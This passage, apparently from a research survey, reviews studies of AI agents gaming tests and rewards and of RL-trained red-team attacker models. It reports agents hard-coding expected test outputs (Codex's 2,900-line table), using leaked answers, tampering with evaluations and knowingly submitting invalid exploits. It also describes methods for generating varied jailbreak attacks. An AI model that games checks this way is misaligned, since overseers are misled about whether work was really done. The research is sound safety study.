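Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found what looks like the opposite of Pan and colleagues' result. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. An agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which check one feature at a time, and revises its program to pass them. Zhao and colleagues then run held-out tests that the agent never sees. These combine the same features and check nothing that the specification doesn't already require. The measure of reward hacking is:

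gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out test scores. This is mostly because nearly all models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was close to 100% minus the held-out score. A model that passes 98% of the visible tests and 80% of the held-out ones has a gap of 18 points, while one that passes 97% and 50% has a gap of 47. The second model wrote a worse program, but its larger gap does not show that it discovered a fault in the tests.

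Zhao and colleagues inspected some of the programs by hand. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its parts could not share information when a query combined several features. They call this feature isolation and say it is not deliberate. It was more common among weaker models, while deliberate exploits were rare overall.

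The most striking deliberate exploit came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rather than from a weaker model. Codex was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It instead built a 2,900-line table of the visible tests' expected outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program controlling the search chose the table because it compared candidates only by their scores on the visible tests.

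A gap between visible and held-out scores can also arise without any exploit. Zhao and colleagues took a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision and ran it on different tests from those used to build it. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, which the earlier tests had never included. Zhao and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, but it looks more like an ordinary oversight. Compilers that did not work at all had a gap of zero, so a small gap is not always a sign of a strong agent.

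Brittle programs can still help someone check a grader. A wrong program that passes reveals a hole in the tests, even if its author didn't know about it, and weaker models produce more such programs. But if most of them pass because the tests never combine features, those programs all lead to the same fix.

### Willingness, ability and breadth

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate three properties. Willingness is how readily an agent uses an exploit it knows about and could carry out. Ability is how well it finds and carries out exploits. Breadth is how many failure classes it covers over many runs.

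The observed rate of a single exploit is the chance that the agent finds it multiplied by the chance that it then uses it. Suppose agent A finds an exploit in 90% of runs but uses it in only 2% of those, while agent B finds it in 20% and uses it in half of those. A's exploit rate is 1.8% and B's is 10%, although A is much better at finding the exploit. Neither rate shows how varied the agent's exploits are. This matters for red teaming because telling an agent to attack can make it more willing to use exploits, but does not make it more able or its attacks more varied.

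Pan and colleagues measured the ability to exploit a proxy reward. Their networks learned from the proxy alone and had no information about what the designer wanted, so reluctance could not have affected the results. Çağatan and Zhao's training runs also mainly show which behaviour a model can find when trained for a high score. SpecBench's gap mostly measures skill at the intended task instead.

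Most recent studies of language models measure willingness to exploit loopholes, though the results also partly reflect ability. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The instructions did not mention cheating or oversight. Every task could be solved honestly, but the environment also offered shortcuts, such as stored answers the agent was not supposed to use. Software checked the logs of each run for exploits.

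Task success did not predict the exploit rate. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and had an exploit rate of 0%, while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in writing before answering), completed 87.9% and had an exploit rate of 11.8%. The clearest comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on imitating example answers, had an exploit rate of 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, had a rate of 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Their task success rates were much closer, at 77.8% and 81.2%.

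A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and it fits the view that reinforcement learning made R1-Zero more willing to exploit. But R1-Zero may also have become better at finding shortcuts, and Thaman notes that the two models' post-training differed as a whole, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The intervals imply about 275 scored runs per model, or about two exploits by V3 and nearly forty by R1-Zero. Thaman also reports V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8% in each of four task families. Those rates are hard to reconcile with the stated sample of roughly 70 runs per family, because even one exploit in 70 runs would be a rate above 1%.

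Thaman then made the tasks harder to do honestly while leaving the same shortcuts in place. No model's exploit rate fell. V3's rose from 0.6% to 3.9%, R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0% to 1.2%, though the last change is too small to be significant by itself. This suggests that a weaker agent might exploit more often than a stronger one on the same task partly because it finds the honest route harder. But it may also be worse at finding the shortcut, so it could exploit either more or less often overall.

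Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, came closer to isolating willingness by designing exploits that take little skill. In one of their eight settings, the model answers a multiple-choice question after learning which wrong answer will probably score highest. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, and exploit rates rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of the starting rate. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Ability still affected the results, because some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything.

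One of the pairs was DeepSeek-V3 and R1, another reasoning model related to V3. R1's exploit rate was 56% higher than V3's, whereas in Thaman's study R1-Zero's rate was about 23 times V3's. The two comparisons used different reasoning models and different tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, avoids comparing figures from different papers when their protocols measured different things. With that caution, the two DeepSeek comparisons agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

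More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model also had at least one setting where the effect reversed. Two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning at all. Thinking longer may help an agent notice an exploit, but may also give it time to decide against using the exploit.

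Exploit rates can be much higher when shortcuts are prominent. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted three families of shortcut in machine-learning tasks, and the judges counted 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. The agents often submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid, which is strong evidence that they were willing to cheat. The benchmark's stated purpose is to measure propensity, not to list all possible failures, so it provides little evidence about the variety of exploits agents can find.

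### Do weaker agents find exploits of their own?

The most useful data on breadth come from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which planted exploits in text games and used software to detect when agents used them. The four kinds of exploit were a file containing the answer, a bug in the game's code, a file revealing the opponent's instructions, and a file that let the agent insert text into what the opponent read. The paper also varied how well the files were hidden, from telling the agent where the answer was to encrypting it. Better hiding lowered the exploit rate, which shows that even an agent willing to use exploits is limited by its ability.

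The experiment covered 12 models and 21 games. The table sorts the models by how often they won when they did not use an exploit, a rough measure of skill, and shows how many of the four kinds of exploit each model used at least once.

| Model | Wins without exploits | Kinds used |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.9% | 4 |
| o3 | 56.0% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 4 |
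| Kimi K2.5 | 55.3% | 4 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 52.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 3 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 51.5% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.7% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.4% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 48.3% | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.6% | 1 |

The stronger half of the models used 3.3 kinds of exploit on average, and the weaker half used 2.2. No kind was exclusive to weaker models. But several of the counts depend on a single session, and the most skilled model used only two kinds, perhaps because it refused to use the others. The table also groups different bugs in different games as one kind. The software could detect only exploits that Roth and colleagues had planted, so it would have missed any others that a weak model happened to find.

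The two models that used only one kind both used the bugs. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable model may do this by accident. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the faulty code accepts a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a player who misunderstands the rules could trigger the bug with an illegal move. A player who considered only legal moves would miss the bug, and an accidental find is as useful as a deliberate one to somebody looking for faults. Weakness could plausibly help in this way, but the overall rates show no sign of an advantage. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least and most skilled models in the table, both used the bugs in 36% of sessions.

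Thaman's results also suggest that models may differ in the kinds of exploits they use. V3 and three other models with low exploit rates mainly used leaked information, while o3 and R1-Zero mainly skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. But Thaman lists only each model's dominant types, and one of the paper's examples of using leaked answers comes from o3. Runs that involved both tampering and leaked information had tampering as their main category, which could make leaks look rarer among the models that tampered. V3 also produced only a handful of exploits, too few to show the range it would use.

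None of these studies reports an exploit that only its weaker agents found. Pan and colleagues may have had a candidate in Riverraid, where some of their networks used a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game kept running. Like the Qbert bug, this was an unplanned fault that only some runs found, but Pan and colleagues do not say how large the successful networks were.

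## What post-training does to the range of a model's answers

Reinforcement learning seems to have made DeepSeek's models more likely to use exploits. It can also make a model's attempts more similar to each other, which matters when choosing between a base model and a post-trained one for the search. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check thousands of attempts per problem.

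### The ideal result of training

Developers often train a model to maximize its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of output y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximize is:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of moving. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, we add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

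r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation and describes the result as the starting model tilted by the reward.

Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The formula then multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them stay the same. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the starting model with its failures removed, which Dymetman (2026) calls the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that if training with this penalty converges, the odds between equally rewarded answers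 end up the same as in the starting model.

Such a model would search very well. Every route to a pass becomes more likely, so it covers more than the starting model does in any given number of tries. The entropy of its answers may still fall, because the failures it no longer produces were also varied.

Training without the penalty can end very differently. Take an invented model that passes a test in three ways, A, B and C, and otherwise fails:

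| Output | Start | Optimum with penalty, 95% passing | No penalty, 95% passing | No penalty, 99% passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 57% | 86.2% | 94.6% |
| B | 3% | 28.5% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| C | 1% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Failure | 90% | 5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

For the last two columns, the model has one adjustable score per output and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Training raises the average reward in many small steps. Each step changes an output's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the current pass rate. A's score therefore rises six times as fast as C's at first, and this ratio grows as A becomes more likely relative to C. By the time 99% of attempts pass, C is rarer than it was at the start.

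This happens even without luck in sampling, and even though A, B and C earn the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that once every attempt passes, the reward does not favor any mix of correct answers over another, so the mix depends on the course of training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure to maximizing average reward, which the penalty merely opposes.

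Graded rewards narrow the range of answers even at the optimum of the penalized objective. If C earned 0.8 instead of 1, the odds of A to C would rise from 6:1 to 13:1 with a β of 0.25, and to 328:1 with a β of 0.05.

### Causes of entropy collapse

Real training also depends on chance. Most of the studies below used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of attempts at a problem, often eight, and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. In the example, A would initially appear in 39% of groups and C in 8%, so most early updates that reinforce A would not reinforce C.

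Dymetman adds that a real network can usually only approximate the filtered model. When β is small, the objective ranks the approximation with the fewest failures highest, however lopsided it is. In a toy case with three correct outputs, when β is small enough, the objective ranks a model that passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time above one that passes 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions.

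Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, varied the training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and identified three influences on entropy. The first is clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 60% can rise to 72% before training stops rewarding further increases, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Raising the upper limit to 28% prevented entropy from collapsing. The second is the number of updates made from each batch of attempts. Under the usual limit, more updates made entropy fall faster. The third is the variety of the training problems, with less varied problems leading to lower entropy.

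A model's performance can improve without a fall in entropy. Jin and colleagues used an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose and ended higher than without the bonus. Entropy also does not reliably predict coverage. Its correlation with pass@64 during training ranged from 0.59 on one mathematics test to −0.32 on a test of following instructions.

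### When base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to competition problems. They also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about images, but in both cases the starting models had already had some post-training.

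The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

The trained models also solved few problems that the starting models missed. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one 20, with 19 in common. Adding the starting model to the trained one would therefore gain four programming problems, while adding the trained model to the starting one would gain one.

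Yue and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model for longer on 2,000 competition-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain at one attempt came early in training, while most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. The early loss is small enough that whether it appears at all depends on the training algorithm. In a comparison of six algorithms on the same test, three produced models that finished slightly above the starting model at 256 attempts, and on an easier test all six did. Base models therefore do not always overtake trained ones at 256 attempts.

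To test whether lower entropy explained the loss, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This narrowed the gap slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. A higher temperature varies the wording of answers as readily as the approach, and it does little to recover an approach that training has made extremely rare.

The sampling method may have exaggerated the gap. At each step, the models could choose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If a post-trained model gives its top token 96%, this rule removes every alternative, even those it would otherwise have chosen occasionally. The rule removes less from a base model that spreads its probability more widely.

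A KL penalty did not help in the one version that Yue and colleagues tried. With a very small β of 0.001, the model did about as well as without the penalty when given one attempt, and much worse when given 128. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), however, finds that if the base model is reasonably capable, a penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. A single weak setting doesn't refute that, but it shows that adding a penalty doesn't guarantee that diversity is preserved.

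Not all post-training narrows the range of a model's answers. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

Answers in the competition mentioned above are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models catch up with trained ones over many attempts because of lucky guesses. They counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

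Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the successful answers to the hardest solvable problems. On school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The crossover also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing probably explains part of the crossover in mathematics but is a poor explanation for the one in programming.

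For exploit search, the objection has less force, because an accidental find still counts as long as someone can reproduce it.

Another reply is that training for longer, or on different problems, can teach a model something new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives this limited support, finding that sustained training modestly improved reasoning. But it also tested 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and the original model solved all of them when sampled 64 times on each.

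In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of post-training depends on what the model can already do. Qu cites one study in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they had learned separately, and another in which applying it directly to partly pretrained models raised the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. In Qu's own experiments with small models, mastering every component skill was not enough if no complete solution turned up during training. A modest number of worked examples made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

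These results are compatible with the table above. Yue and colleagues trained for longer on the same 2,000 problems, which tends to make a model repeat itself. A longer run that keeps adding problems the model can only sometimes solve could well teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

The dispute is partly about what "can solve" means. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) observes that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. An unrestricted language model gives every possible output some probability, so it would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. "Can solve" is therefore only meaningful for a stated number of attempts.

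### How a model loses a rare solution

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the crossover to the model committing to the wrong kind of answer. If the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains no correct attempt 92% of the time. All eight scores are then equal, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the parameters that all problems share and make the model more confident in general. If this makes the rare solution even rarer before training has reinforced it often enough, the model settles on a wrong answer.

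If Zhou's account is right, losses should be concentrated in problems with rare solutions, and becoming more confident should do no harm on easy problems. The account also predicts that a higher temperature won't bring back a solution whose probability is already close to zero, which fits Yue and colleagues' temperature test.

Zhou's own data are less convincing. The figures for the base model and one of the trained models at 1 and 256 attempts are identical to those Yue and colleagues published, even though Zhou describes training for 1,000 steps and they trained for 150. Zhou also counts more lost problems in the subset with rare solutions than in the full set. The arithmetic behind the argument holds, but the argument needs an independent test.

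Narrowing can begin before reinforcement learning. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) first trained a 3-billion-parameter programming model to imitate example solutions, using between one and nearly six passes through the examples. With more passes, the model's entropy fell by almost half and its success rate on a single attempt rose from 15% to 19%, while its pass@64 stayed between 90% and 93%.

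The difference appeared when each version went through the same reinforcement learning. The version with one pass peaked at a pass@10 of 81%, and the one with nearly six passes peaked at 48%. Aphale and Liu conclude that the chance of sampling a solution collapsed during reinforcement learning, while the set of problems the model could solve did not. When the success rate falls below about 8%, most groups of eight attempts contain only failures, and learning stalls.

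A fuller test, with 128 samples per problem, found a much smaller gap after reinforcement learning, 60% against 55%. A larger model from another family, which started with a higher success rate, showed no such reversal. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but an exploit search with a fixed budget is very unlikely to find a failure class that has become very rare.

### Why entropy and coverage differ

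For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the chance that an attempt is correct, not on whether the correct attempts use one method or ten. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) tested how much pass@k misses as a result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school word problems, either with GRPO or by having it imitate the shortest of its own correct solutions.

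GRPO lowered entropy and the number of different answers, while the imitation method raised both. The correct solutions from GRPO also shared more three-word sequences, scoring about 15% lower for variety. Yet both methods had a pass@32 of about 97%. On harder problems, where scores had more room to differ, the methods' scores differed at one and two attempts but not clearly at four or more.

The 15% difference is in wording, so it does not show that the GRPO model knew fewer methods. It does show that variety can change while pass@k stays the same. Greater variety also does not guarantee a higher pass@k. Rath and colleagues cite an experiment in which one training method left a model with higher entropy than reinforcement learning did but a lower pass@16. They also note that GRPO raised entropy in another group's experiments with larger models, so the direction of its effect is unsettled.

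### Controlling entropy during training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, developed a method that keeps entropy close to a chosen target. Training adds correct answers sampled at a higher temperature when entropy is below the target and at a lower temperature when it is above. The added answers make up less than 2% of the samples.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with GRPO and with other ways of preventing collapse, using five mathematics competitions. The table gives the average pass@32:

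| Starting model | GRPO | Best other method | SCOPE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.8% | 39.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 39.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3% | 70.7% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.7% | 29.3% | 32.3% |

The advantage over GRPO is consistent, but this comparison leaves out the base models, so it cannot show whether the method recovers what training usually loses. A separate test of Qwen2.5-7B included the base model. With 1,024 attempts at each of 60 problems from two competitions, the base model solved 46, the GRPO version 41 and the SCOPE-RL version 49. This suggests that reinforcement learning need not reduce coverage, though the three-problem lead over the base model could be chance.

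Wang and colleagues tried four entropy targets on one model, and the second-lowest gave the best average accuracy, so more entropy was not always better.

### More tries from a cheaper model

*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) compared a smaller and a larger model using the same amount of computing, rather than the same number of attempts as in the studies above. The smaller model needs less computing per attempt, so it gets more attempts. In these experiments, it could solve more problems and produced more varied solutions. It also made more errors, and more of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Even so, models trained on the smaller model's solutions consistently did better than models trained on the larger one's.

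Suppose a weak model's attempts cost a third as much as a strong model's. On a problem that the strong model solves with probability q per attempt, the weak model breaks even if its probability p satisfies (1 − p)³ = 1 − q. If q is 20%, p has to be 7.2%. The break-even point for a given problem is the same for every budget, because the number of attempts grows in the same proportion for both models.

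The weaker model's advantage comes from its lower price, which allows more attempts on the same budget, so it can cover more problems even if its success rate per attempt is lower on every one. In an exploit search, its higher error rate would add to the cost if people have to check each reported find. Prices and models have changed a great deal since 2024, so the result is a reason to repeat the comparison with current ones.

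### From mathematics to exploits

None of these studies compares how well a base model and its post-trained version find exploits. They measure success at tasks with known correct answers, using models of at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. These differences affect how far the results apply to searches for exploits.

Finding all ten failure classes in a grader is like solving ten mathematics problems that share a prompt. A searcher that always found the same class would still have a pass@k of nearly 100%, so a useful comparison would have to count the classes among the successful attacks. The loss of variety that Rath and colleagues found among correct answers could matter more in exploit searches than in mathematics.

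A model can start to search more narrowly for exploits without being trained on them. When Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, entropy also fell on prompts from other fields, though by less. It is unknown whether this drop means that the model finds fewer classes of failure or only that it words its answers in fewer ways.

A base model's wider range of answers is little help if most of its attempts fail before they test anything. A mathematics problem takes one written answer, but attacking a grader may take many correct actions in a row. If an attack takes 20 steps, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in 67% of attempts. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it in about 1% of attempts, and at 50% the rate falls to about one in a million.

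Finally, exploits may be rewarded differently from ordinary solutions, depending on the training. If a pass-or-fail grader accepts an exploit, it gives the exploit the same reward as an honest solution, so the penalized optimum raises the probability of both by the same factor. Repeated updates then favour whichever was more common at the start, which could leave a model with one dominant exploit or with none. If later training punishes exploits, the same formula makes them rarer. With a β of 0.25, a reward of −1 instead of 0 cuts an exploit's odds relative to an unpunished answer by a factor of 55. A comparison between a post-trained model and its base model would therefore have to distinguish reluctance to use exploits from a loss of range.

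## Red-team models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, called attackers, to search for failures in another model, called the target. A grader, usually a third model, judges whether the target's reply is harmful. An attacker can miss whole classes of failure if training narrows the range of attacks it tries.

### Near-copies of one question

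Much of this research builds on *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another. Their simplest method, zero-shot sampling, was to prompt a pretrained model for questions without showing it any examples. In few-shot sampling, they added randomly selected earlier questions to the prompt, favouring those that had drawn harmful replies. They also fine-tuned the model on its successful questions, making only one pass through the data to preserve variety. Finally, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how harmful the replies to its questions were.

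They pointed out that only a few questions among thousands or millions had to draw harmful behaviour. By that standard, an attacker with a low success rate can still be useful if its successes differ from each other.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, later ran simple versions of the last three methods against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model. They took their example prompts from existing collections of harmful requests. Each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts, which they also tried on ten other models:

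| Method | Success per attempt, Gemma-2b-it | Success per attempt, ten other models | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot sampling | 18.3% | 7.7% to 27.3% | high |
| Supervised learning | 3.9% | 0.2% to 6.3% | high |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one | almost none |

Zero-shot sampling can be even weaker. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that it succeeded in 0.1% of attempts against another small model.

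The attacker trained by reinforcement learning wrote nearly the same question every time. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) includes six questions written by another attacker, which was trained the same way against a different target. All six asked how to get into a secure network, in only two different wordings.

On Gemma-2b-it, the few-shot sampler produced about 190 successful attacks and the attacker trained by reinforcement learning produced about 1,010. Nobody sorted them into failure classes, but the sampler's successes almost certainly covered more classes, because they were varied while the trained attacker's were near-copies of each other. This is the clearest case in this literature of a weaker searcher finding failures that a stronger one missed, although the stronger one was not rewarded for varying its attacks.

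### Bonuses for novelty

The obvious fix is to add an incentive for diversity. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, gave the attacker a bonus for prompts that differed from its earlier ones in wording and embedding. This resembles novelty search, except that the attacker still earns a reward for success.

Later comparisons disagree about how well the novelty bonus works. Zhao and colleagues tested it against a small model based on GPT-2. The success rate fell only from 88.5% to 86.8%, while the average embedding distance between successful attacks rose from 0.031 to 0.360. But in Lee and colleagues' test on Gemma-2b-it, the attacker never succeeded. Against another safety-trained model, Llama-2-7b-chat, their data from this method had an average distance of 0.85 but contained no successful attacks. An attacker trained on the sum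 of two rewards can earn the novelty bonus even when its attacks fail, and it will then score highly on diversity if the score is computed over all attempts.

DiveR-CT, Zhao and colleagues' method, trains the attacker to reach a threshold of success instead of maximizing it. Training raises the weight on harmfulness when the attacker's average score is below the threshold and lowers it when the score is above. Once the attacker meets the threshold, it gains nothing by making its attacks more harmful, so the remaining incentive is to vary them.

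DiveR-CT also changes the attacker's novelty bonus. The curiosity bonus compares a new attack with the average of all past ones, so an attacker can keep getting it by repeating one unusual prompt. Suppose the history holds 1,000 attacks and a new one has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. After 16 repeats, its average similarity to the history is only (1,000 × 0.2 + 16 × 1)/1,016 = 0.21. DiveR-CT instead compares each attack with its 16 nearest neighbours, as novelty search does. After 16 repeats, those neighbours are all copies, so the similarity is 1 and the bonus disappears.

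Zhao and colleagues trained all the attackers for the same number of steps, repeated each run three times, and measured diversity over successful attacks only. They also adjusted the settings to compare methods at similar success rates. At about 69% success, the average distance was 0.391 for DiveR-CT and 0.363 for the curiosity bonus. At about 87%, the averages were 0.378 and 0.360, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

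DiveR-CT also reports a result about kinds of attack rather than distances. With a grader that used finer categories, its method produced cybersecurity attacks that neither the curiosity-driven attacker nor plain reinforcement learning had found. The paper does not report whether zero-shot sampling found any.

A separate grader not used in training also scored the attacks. Plain reinforcement learning had a much lower success rate with this grader, so many of its apparent successes depended on quirks of the original one. Those attacks were specification exploits against the red-teaming setup and revealed little about the target.

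### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues trained the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If three attacks have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, it should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a model that only maximizes reward would produce just the first.

For a prompt x, let s(x) be the average log probability that the grader assigns to "harmful" for the target's replies, and let p₀(x) be the pretrained model's probability of writing x. The reward is:

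R(x) = exp(s(x)/β) · p₀(x)^(1/γ)

The constants β and γ set how much harmfulness and natural wording count. Training minimizes the squared error

[log Z + log p(x) − log R(x)]²

where p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x and Z is a number that the program learns along with the attacker. The error is zero for every prompt only if p(x) = R(x)/Z. It therefore penalizes an attack that has become too common as well as one that is too rare. With γ = 1, the ideal result is the same tilted starting model that penalized reinforcement learning would ideally reach.

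On its own, the method produced an attacker that succeeded in only 11.6% of attempts on Gemma-2b-it, a lower rate than the few-shot sampler's. Lee and colleagues found β hard to set, because small changes gave either repetitive attacks or harmless ones. They therefore added a second stage. They saved every first-stage prompt that passed thresholds for both harmfulness and natural wording, then went back to the original pretrained model and trained it to imitate all of these prompts equally.

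The second stage raised success to 85.2% on Gemma-2b-it and to between 22.9% and 77.2% on the other ten models. It beat the few-shot sampler on all eleven, so the sampler's advantage over plain reinforcement learning does not extend to all trained attackers.

Extra computation does not explain the improvement. On Llama-2-7b-chat, both stages together took less than two days, while plain reinforcement learning took more than five. The average distance on that model was 0.68 over all attempts, and 62.7% of the attempts succeeded.

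### Goals chosen in advance

A developer can give the attacker different kinds of harm to pursue rather than relying on it to think of them. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write thousands of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether the target's reply met it. For each goal, the attacker made a series of attempts and was rewarded for differing from its earlier attempts in the series.

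The aim was for attempts to differ in tactics, not just in subject. Two attacks on different subjects may both ask for the same kind of satirical article. The program therefore compared the attempts' embeddings only after removing the part that the goals could account for. It also penalized length, because the attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo. Each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 goals, and the diversity figures cover all attempts, successful or not.

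| Attacker | Success per attempt | Overall diversity | Diversity of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example in prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, series, reward for new tactics | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The untrained attacker looks the most diverse, but 99% of the attacks used to calculate its diversity score failed. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, which counted only successful attacks, zero-shot sampling had an average distance of 0.018, the lowest of any method. The two studies used different prompts and targets, so their results don't directly contradict each other. They do show that a diversity score for an untrained sampler means little unless we know which attempts it covers.

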